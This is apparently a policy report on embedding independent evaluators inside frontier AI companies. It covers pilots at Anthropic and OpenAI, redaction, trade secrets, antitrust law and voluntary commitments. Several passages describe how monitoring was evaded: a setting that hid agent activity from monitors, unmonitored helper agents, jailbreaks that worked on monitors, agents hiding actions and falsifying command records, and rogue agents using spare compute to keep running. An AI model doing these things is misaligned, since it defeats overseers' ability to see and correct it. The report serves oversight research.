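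People who work alongside a company's staff for years may start to see things its way, or hope for a job there. The design therefore rotates assessors, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, and imposes a waiting period before they can join the company or a competitor. Senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Where evaluators are too scarce to rotate, colleagues based outside the company could periodically review their findings.

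The direct evidence for the design comes from a few short pilots. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the monitors ignored it. The monitors also missed helper agents that other agents had started, a bug Anthropic fixed in less than a day. Simple jailbreaks worked on the monitors even when the monitors' instructions warned of the attack. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to find the faulty setting.

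A pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August had similar results. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and that the two researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, more than two months after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not tell readers where it had done so.

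These pilots are good evidence that one or two people with inside access can quickly find faults that the company has missed. They do not show that assessors would stay effective after several years, or that they would be effective at companies that had not volunteered, as both of these had. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants show that a permanent presence is practical. However, they work for a government agency that can close the plant, while an AI company can ask its assessors to leave.

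Charnock and colleagues pose seven design questions, none about who should pay. A developer could adopt almost the whole design without contributing to a shared fund. It may still hesitate because, as Charnock and colleagues warn, voluntary assessments expose the companies that host them to bad publicity and lawsuits, while companies that refuse avoid those risks.

### METR's report on four companies

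METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how much access several competing developers will give the same evaluator. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company answered a detailed questionnaire about its models' abilities, its own use of AI and its monitoring. Only Anthropic hosted an embedded assessor, whose findings went into the report.

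According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. This information revealed practices that readers could not have learned from public documents. For instance, the companies varied in how carefully they tracked internal use of computing power. Weak tracking could let a rogue agent use spare computing power to keep itself running.

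METR left some supporting context out of the public version and did not mark every omission, so readers cannot always tell how much evidence for its conclusions is missing. The questionnaire also relies on self-reporting, and METR could check companies' answers about their monitoring against the live system only at Anthropic.

METR's report is the closest existing example of a common evaluation standard without pooled funding. METR asked four competitors, including Meta, the same questions and took no money from any of them. Placing an assessor inside the other three companies would have been much harder, because three more visits like the one at Anthropic would have taken one person another nine weeks.

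### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter signed by more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter asks every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators and sets five conditions. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether a non-contributor could meet each condition, which the letter does not discuss.

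| Condition | What the letter asks for | Possible without a shared fund? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The developer does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and makes no payment that depends on findings. The evaluator controls its own text and discloses conflicts of interest. | Yes |
| Different viewpoints | Several organisations with different expertise, which can say where they disagree | Yes, but one company has to host them all |
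| Transparency | Evaluators publish their methods, access, terms and findings, and can speak directly to the board. Redactions are quick and limited to a few purposes. | Yes |
| Protection from retaliation | No retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report | Partly; someone has to guarantee the money |
| Access | The same as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees | Yes |

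Three of the conditions depend mainly on what the developer is willing to sign. Embedding several organisations costs more, but a large company can afford it. A shared fund has a clear advantage only in promising continued funding, because no single company could cut off an evaluator that criticised it.

There are other ways to provide that promise. METR already has it from its donors. A developer could also provide it by putting several years' fees in escrow at the start, with a third party releasing the money on a fixed schedule whatever the evaluator found. In the earlier example of an auditor who risked $2.5 million in future fees by writing a critical report, five years' fees in escrow would cost the developer $5 million and remove the risk for those years, though the auditor might still hope to be hired for a sixth year.

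### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised and arranged

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised more than the pilots delivered. Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team whether or not other companies did the same. He promised the team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Part of the purpose was to verify that a developer follows its stated safety practices. On the same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this with "employee-like access". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella expressed general support, though Nadella warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

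Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 18 September that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The announcement came out on the same day as the Forum's letter and seems to conflict with the letter's first condition, because Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products.

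METR better fits the letter's conditions on money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio is also working with Anthropic, which was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether this approach will create meaningful oversight. METR's first reports should help answer that, particularly if they list any requests Anthropic refused.

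OpenAI took two months to sign its first agreements. On 16 November it announced a pilot phase with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

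| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
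| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

These projects are useful, and no law required OpenAI to arrange them, but they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that assessors in only two of the four projects seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's project is narrower than METR had proposed. As thezvi notes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI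 keeps its safety commitments, which was a central purpose of Amodei's original pledge.

OpenAI responded that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Standards are indeed lacking, but that doesn't explain why the first contracts offer less than OpenAI's chief executive promised. OpenAI presented the contracts as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than that promise.

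### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, before it signed these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson told CNBC they had broken the company's rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it remains committed to embedding assessors.

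Balesni later wrote that, in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. He also said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company might search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

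It is unclear from the public record who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because the information an assessor most needs is often sensitive. An employee who answers an assessor's question candidly might break a confidentiality rule, and the company could enforce that rule for good or bad reasons.

The November terms give staff a clearer but narrow channel to Apollo's assessors. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage employees who want to report something managers have overlooked.

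Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is a reasonable protection against rumour, but OpenAI can also use it to keep a true but awkward statement out of the report. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The dispute also reveals a gap in the Forum's letter, whose fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. Under a better agreement, the company would tell staff in advance which subjects they may discuss with assessors, let them do so privately, and promise not to punish them for it. The company would also specify what staff must not hand over, such as customers' data, so that it could still act against real breaches.

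### Unreliable records and scarce assessors

Even full access does not guarantee that assessors get reliable evidence, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that made the record of their commands differ from what they had actually done. Even an assessor who read every transcript would therefore have had an incomplete and partly false account.

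Test results can be hard to interpret even with good records. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about a model outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who also worked on the GovAI design, added that results get noisier as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents. Embedded assessors would study these systems and groups, so they will need to state test conditions in their reports at least as carefully as developers do in system cards.

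Assessors inside a company may also come to depend on it. METR admitted that concern for developers' goodwill affected some of its judgement calls after only six days at OpenAI, and an assessor who hopes to stay for years has more to lose. The field is small, and personal ties make the problem worse. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. People from the companies often understand the systems best, and such links do not show that a finding is biased, but they give critics an easy reason to dismiss a report.

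There are also very few assessors. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If each of the three areas in the GovAI design needed a team the size of Apollo's at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, evaluators would have to supply

6 people × 3 areas × 6 companies = 108 people,

more than twice METR's entire staff. Strict waiting periods and bans on past ties would shrink the pool further. More money would help to train assessors, and a shared fund could provide it, but so could donors, governments or companies acting alone, as the planned spending by Anthropic and Accenture shows. In the meantime, a developer that wants to delay can truthfully say that it could not find anyone.

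### An observer seat for a non-contributor

A company that won't yet host assessors could have a smaller role. If the contributors to a shared fund set up an oversight committee to receive assessors' reports and decide what they examine next, a non-contributor could send an observer who reads the papers and speaks at meetings but has no vote. This suggestion is an inference from the arrangements above and appears in neither the Forum's letter nor the recommendations by Charnock and colleagues.

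A non-voting observer seat would let the non-contributor object early to a test that favoured its competitors. Such favouritism is part of what worries Aidan Gomez of Cohere. The non-contributor's engineers would also understand the standard better if the company later adopted it. Only contributors would vote, as a benefit of paying. To limit leaks, the observer should not work on the company's models and should see only versions of the reports with trade secrets removed.

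But a non-contributing company with an observer seat could learn about its competitors' weaknesses without revealing anything about itself. The committee could therefore require something in return for the seat, such as reports in the common form or the full findings of the company's own auditor.

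## What commercial secrecy and competition law prevent

Before a competitor's observer can read an assessor's report, someone has to remove the trade secrets. Whoever does this has a lot of power, because companies describe several different kinds of information as commercially sensitive. Competition law also limits what the companies may decide together after reading the report.

### What counts as a trade secret

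Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is worth money because other people do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets uses nearly the same test. A developer's method for training a model easily meets this test. But the law protects the method only against theft, breach of confidence and similar misconduct, so a competitor that discovers it through its own experiments is free to use it.

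The owner of a trade secret can show it to an outsider who has promised confidentiality without losing legal protection. Publishing the secret ends that protection, as the Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Trade-secret law is therefore a good reason for a developer not to print its training recipe in a system card, but a poor reason to withhold the recipe from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

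Developers also withhold findings that could help an attacker. Publishing the setting that hid an agent's activity from Anthropic's monitors would have been dangerous before Anthropic fixed it. Fixing a flaw often removes the danger of publishing it, but a workable method for making a pathogen would stay dangerous.

Other findings embarrass a developer without helping its competitors. SecureBio's report that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, for example, gave OpenAI's competitors nothing to copy. Some cases are borderline, because courts can protect knowledge of what doesn't work, and a list of failed safety techniques would save a competitor time and money. It is much harder to justify keeping a bare failure rate secret on those grounds.

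The American statute also gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to private evaluators, so an OpenAI employee who told METR the same secret could not rely on it.

### What evaluators ask for

| Request | What it reveals | Who must not see it | What fails without it |
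|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access to an unreleased model | What the model can do, and that a launch is probably near | Competitors, and investors who could trade on it | Any independent test before release |
| A version without safeguards | Detailed help with weapons or cyberattacks | Criminals and hostile governments | A test of the most the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards |
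| Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out an answer) | How the model solves problems, in a form that others can train on | Competitors | A test of whether the model suspects it is in a test, or plans to deceive |
| Training details | Data sources, methods and costs | Competitors | A check on whether test questions leaked into training, or training rewarded bad behaviour |
| Weights | The whole model, which a thief could run or alter | Anyone without a strong need | Independent study of the model's internal workings, or of what further training could bring out |
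| Internal incident logs | Past failures, unrepaired weaknesses and sometimes customers' data | Attackers, and anyone with no right to the customers' data | An investigation of an incident, or a check on whether monitoring works |

The amount of access matters as much as the kind. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an existing open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. With a simple method for making it reason longer, the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. A competitor that copied a few thousand traces could therefore skip a lot of research, while an assessor who read a hundred traces on a screen and quoted three sentences would gain almost none of that benefit.

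Even ordinary access to a model can reveal more than its developer intended. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues spent less than $20 on queries to two older OpenAI models and recovered one complete layer of their weights. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

A full copy of the weights is a different matter, because nobody can undo its theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker might steal them. Few nonprofits could defend against all of these on their own computers. But evaluators rarely need a copy, since the developer can let them run their experiments on its machines. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, warns that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access and that stricter security will make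 access harder. It is looking for projects that would ease the conflict between security and access.

### Checking without disclosure

Evaluators have tried reading on the developer's premises more than any other method. METR's investigators read OpenAI's transcripts this way after the Hugging Face incident. US courts use a similar arrangement in patent cases between competitors. The Northern California federal court's model order lets the other side's lawyers and experts read source code in a secured room, on a computer without an internet connection, and print only limited parts of the code.

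OpenAI accepted a comparable arrangement in 2024, when it let authors who were suing it over copyright inspect its training data at its San Francisco office. In a related case that year, lawyers for *The New York Times* complained that OpenAI's engineers had erased programs and search results from a machine the company had lent the lawyers. OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper had asked for. Either way, assessors who work on a developer's computers should insist on keeping a separate copy of their notes.

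#### Secure remote environments

Evaluators can also work through a restricted connection. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that outside researchers used to study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. The researchers wrote their analysis code using made-up data with the same structure as the real data. Company staff checked the code, ran it on the real data and returned only the result. This protects the data well, but the company sees every question in advance and can refuse the awkward ones.

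A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it, could solve that problem. The developer loads its weights, the evaluator loads its secret questions, and only the agreed scores come out. The chip also issues a signed statement of which program it ran. Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and OpenMined have tried this together, but with harmless stand-ins for the real model and questions.

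Someone with physical access to a server, such as a developer or its cloud provider, can break the security of some enclaves. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used such access to extract the secret keys of several enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment.

#### Cryptographic proofs and fingerprints

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer and keep the weights secret. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes per input. At that speed, proving the answers to a test of 300 questions would take up to

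300 × 15 minutes = 4,500 minutes, or 75 hours.

That might be acceptable for one test of a small model, but frontier models are much larger, and tests of agents produce far more text. Such a proof also can't establish that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, so for now this is only a proposal for frontier evaluation.

A much simpler technique is available today. Standard software can compute a digital fingerprint of any file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. A developer could publish the fingerprint of its unredacted safety report on release day. An investigator who obtained the report three years later could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the original. This wouldn't prove that the report was true, but it would prevent the company from rewriting the report undetected.

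#### Confidential reports with public summaries

Evaluators can give a full report to the company or a regulator and publish a shorter one, as METR did in its study of four developers. Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing AI development, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a similar arrangement required by law. According to Hot Air's critical account, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), he would require companies to share key sensitive material with independent evaluators or regulators, but not necessarily to publish it.

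Banking shows the risk of relying on confidential reports alone. US bank examiners' findings are secret by law. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Depositors could not have known about them, and supervisors acted on them too slowly. A public summary of an AI assessment should therefore include at least the conclusion, the number of serious findings still open and how long each has been open.

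### Non-disclosure terms and publication vetoes

A non-disclosure agreement can protect real secrets without giving the developer control over the evaluator's conclusions. Developers often get both secrecy and control, as in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

A sponsor's veto can delay the publication of unfavorable research, as has happened in medicine. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, a popular thyroid drug, paid the pharmacist Betty Dong to compare it with cheaper alternatives. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. Dong found that the drugs were equivalent, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* accepted her paper. She withdrew it in early 1995, shortly before publication, because the company's new owner had threatened legal action. It was published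 in 1997. In 2001, the editors of leading medical journals said they would refuse studies whose sponsors could block publication.

AI evaluators could copy a compromise common in university research contracts, which gives the sponsor a fixed period, often 30 to 90 days, to identify confidential information before publication. The sponsor can have a secret formula removed but can't block the study. For a model release, the period would have to be much shorter. A neutral lawyer could settle disputes about what is secret, and the evaluator should always be free to say publicly that it ended an evaluation.

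### Redaction in California and confidentiality in Europe

California's SB 53 lets large developers redact their safety frameworks and transparency reports only where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must also describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting.

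This is a sensible rule, and stricter than the terms of OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research, which did not let the evaluators mark where text had been redacted. But it covers only the documents that SB 53 requires, so a developer can still negotiate worse terms with an outside evaluator. The developer's lawyers decide which redactions are necessary, and no official approves them in advance. The state would normally look at the full text only if it began an investigation.

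Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national regulators and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, in the information they receive. They must ask only for data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. These duties cover the documents that developers of general-purpose models have to supply. Under these rules, a developer can't withhold required information from the Commission simply by calling it a trade secret.

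Article 78 has exceptions, including one for public-interest disclosures of wrongdoing, but it gives officials more reason to withhold ordinary findings than to publish them. It makes regulatory review easier but does little to help customers compare two companies.

### Whether secrecy is a real limit or an excuse

Developers have their best case on weights, training methods and large collections of reasoning traces. A leak could cost them years of research or hand a dangerous model to a hostile government. The risk also grows with the number of outsiders. Suppose each organisation with deep access has a 2% chance per year of a serious leak, a figure invented for illustration. With six such organisations, the chance of at least one leak is

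1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%.

The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to host several organisations. Doing so creates a real security risk, and a developer could reasonably give each organisation only what its task requires.

The argument against the developers is that most of the information readers lack falls outside these categories. Nobody could copy a model from the number of attempts it had at each question, the length of the testing period or a list of the tests that the company's monitors did not cover. The Hugging Face investigation and the copyright cases also show that OpenAI can let outsiders see very sensitive material when it wants to or has to.

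Developers' willingness to allow testing often seems to matter more than security. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Fladgate, reports that Anthropic decided not to give the British institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release. Anthropic, like most major developers, had allowed such tests over the previous two years, so it already knew how to arrange them securely.

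Companies also share information with competitors when it suits them. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

The US Constitution also allows the government to require disclosure, within limits. *Monsanto* concerned a law that made pesticide companies submit health and safety data. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had no claim to compensation for data it submitted after Congress had made clear that the government could publish it. But in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. An AI developer's safety results look more like the pesticide data than the cigarette ingredients, which seem closer to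 its training recipes.

On balance, commercial secrecy is a real limit on who may copy material and a manageable limit on who may inspect it. It is mostly an excuse for not publishing test conditions and results.

### What competitors may agree among themselves

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". The lawyer Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts apply it in two ways. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves ("per se"), normally without considering the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

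Courts normally judge a shared test standard under the rule of reason, because each company still decides what to build, what to charge and when to sell, and customers can compare products more easily. But an agreement to share a release date limits what the companies offer for sale, so a court could rule it illegal without considering whether it improved safety.

The table ranks some possible agreements by risk. The middle two rows are inferences from these principles, since no court has ruled on such arrangements in AI.

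| Agreement among competitors | Likely US treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same tests and report format | Usually lawful | Each company still makes its own commercial decisions |
| Warn one another about attacks and weaknesses | Usually lawful if the warnings are technical | US agencies accepted similar sharing of cyber threats in 2014 |
| Give testers at least 20 working days before a launch | Uncertain | It delays products, but each company picks its own date |
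| Hold back a model that fails a shared test | Uncertain, and riskier | A court could see a safety standard or an agreed limit on output |
| Stop work when a competitor's model fails | High risk | One company's failure reduces another's output |
| Release nothing before an agreed date | Probably illegal per se | It directly restricts output |

The fifth row comes from *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), which describes a scheme in which all developers pause similar work when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells everyone when to stop. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement but still risky. It points out that the commitments, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would also help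 prove that an agreement existed.

Safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Few company lawyers would want to rely on a court's leniency, however.

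Two competition cases against carmakers are more relevant. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest US carmakers and their trade association over a joint programme to develop pollution controls, alleging that they had used it to avoid competing, partly by agreeing on when to install new devices. The defendants settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

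An AI standard should therefore set a minimum. If members promised not to test more thoroughly than the standard requires, or not to advertise better results, their agreement would start to look like the diesel cartel.

Sharing information can raise competition concerns even when companies have made no agreement. A competitor that tests an unreleased model learns roughly when it will go on sale and what it can do. A neutral evaluator avoids most of this problem by withholding each company's results from the others until the model is released. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are instead negotiating a binding contract to test each other's commercially available models, under which each would promise not to keep the other's data. Because these models are already on sale, the tests would reveal little about future launches.

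### Routes to legal certainty

Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe a plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge that plan. In 2014 it cleared a proposal by the company CyberPoint for businesses to share information about cyberattacks. A favourable letter doesn't stop state governments or private parties from suing, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

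The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also protects some joint work by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standards bodies. If a body notifies the government of its work, anyone who sues it successfully over that work can recover only their actual losses. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, a standards body must be open and balanced, follow fair procedures, hear appeals and work by consensus. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning, would therefore gain a legal advantage by giving outsiders a real say.

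The Act excludes joint ventures' agreements to restrict the marketing or distribution of products, and Felstead thinks this leaves development pauses unprotected. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise describes the Act's protection as only partial for companies that want to slow development together.

The other possibility is general guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said on 17 September 2026 that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern,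 and that none had yet asked.

Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) would welcome guidance but oppose a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that guidance is easier to change than a statute if new technology makes the rules obsolete.

### Amodei's request for a waiver

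In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He wanted developers to coordinate on slowing development as well as on safety standards, so his request covered much more than a shared test.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected three days later, stressing that he was giving his personal opinion. According to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

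Former officials held views similar to Lehane's. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The lawyer Evan Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies can do more safety work together than the dispute suggests.

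Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in *The American Conservative*, argues that Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and other established companies at the expense of newcomers.

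Amodei and Lehane may both be right about the law, because they are talking about different activities. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can very probably write common tests without a waiver. Agreeing on how fast to develop models would carry real legal risk. A promise by the agencies not to sue would not protect the companies from private lawsuits, and only Congress could give them full protection.

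The critics' suspicion gained some support on 7 October, when Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go much further than a waiver for conversations. The request gives lawmakers a reason to keep the testing standard separate from any agreement on the pace of development, although it doesn't prove bad faith, since a slowdown would need broader protection.

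### How contributors may treat a non-contributor

Antitrust law gives a developer little excuse for refusing to be tested. If it hires an evaluator on its own, or reports its results in a published format, it makes no agreement with its competitors. It has more reason to be cautious about joining a committee that discusses unreleased products.

The law also restrains the companies that do pay. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to attend a meeting of the US National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. A plastic manufacturer sued, and a jury put its losses at $3.8 million, which the law tripled. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), even though the steel companies had followed the association's rules. Founders of an AI standards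 body could face the same kind of claim if they shaped the tests to keep out open models, as Cohere's Aidan Gomez fears they might.

Contributors could also face antitrust liability for withholding the tests. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a group that shuts out a competitor is most at risk when it has market power or controls something the competitor needs to compete. A certificate could meet the second condition if large customers or insurers demanded it. The risk would be much lower if any developer could take the tests at a reasonable price, whether or not it had paid into the fund. Contributors could still keep votes and early information for themselves.

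## How voluntary commitments have been kept

A developer can promise to run common tests, admit reviewers and publish the results without paying into a fund, and competition law does not prevent this. Because no law requires companies to make or keep such public promises, they are useful only if companies usually keep them. Frontier developers have signed four sets of these voluntary commitments since 2023. The table shows which of ten developers signed each set, and which four founded the AI Safety Fund, the industry's pooled fund for research.

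| Company | Founded the AI Safety Fund | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
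| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four. Microsoft helped found the fund but is not a party to the accord, while Meta is a party to the accord but did not help found the fund. Whether a company paid into the fund therefore poorly predicts which promises it will make.

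### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. On evaluation, they promised to have testers inside and outside the company attack models to find their faults (red-teaming), and to report publicly on what their models can do, where the models fail and how the company tested their safety. The promises had no deadlines, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

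The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market, so none of the promises applied to weaker models. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, which extended the promises to companies behind the frontier.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on the eight promises, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

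The 16 companies scored 53% on average, from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. All of them reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every risk on the White House's list, and only those two had agreements that gave the US government's testing institute direct access to their models. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

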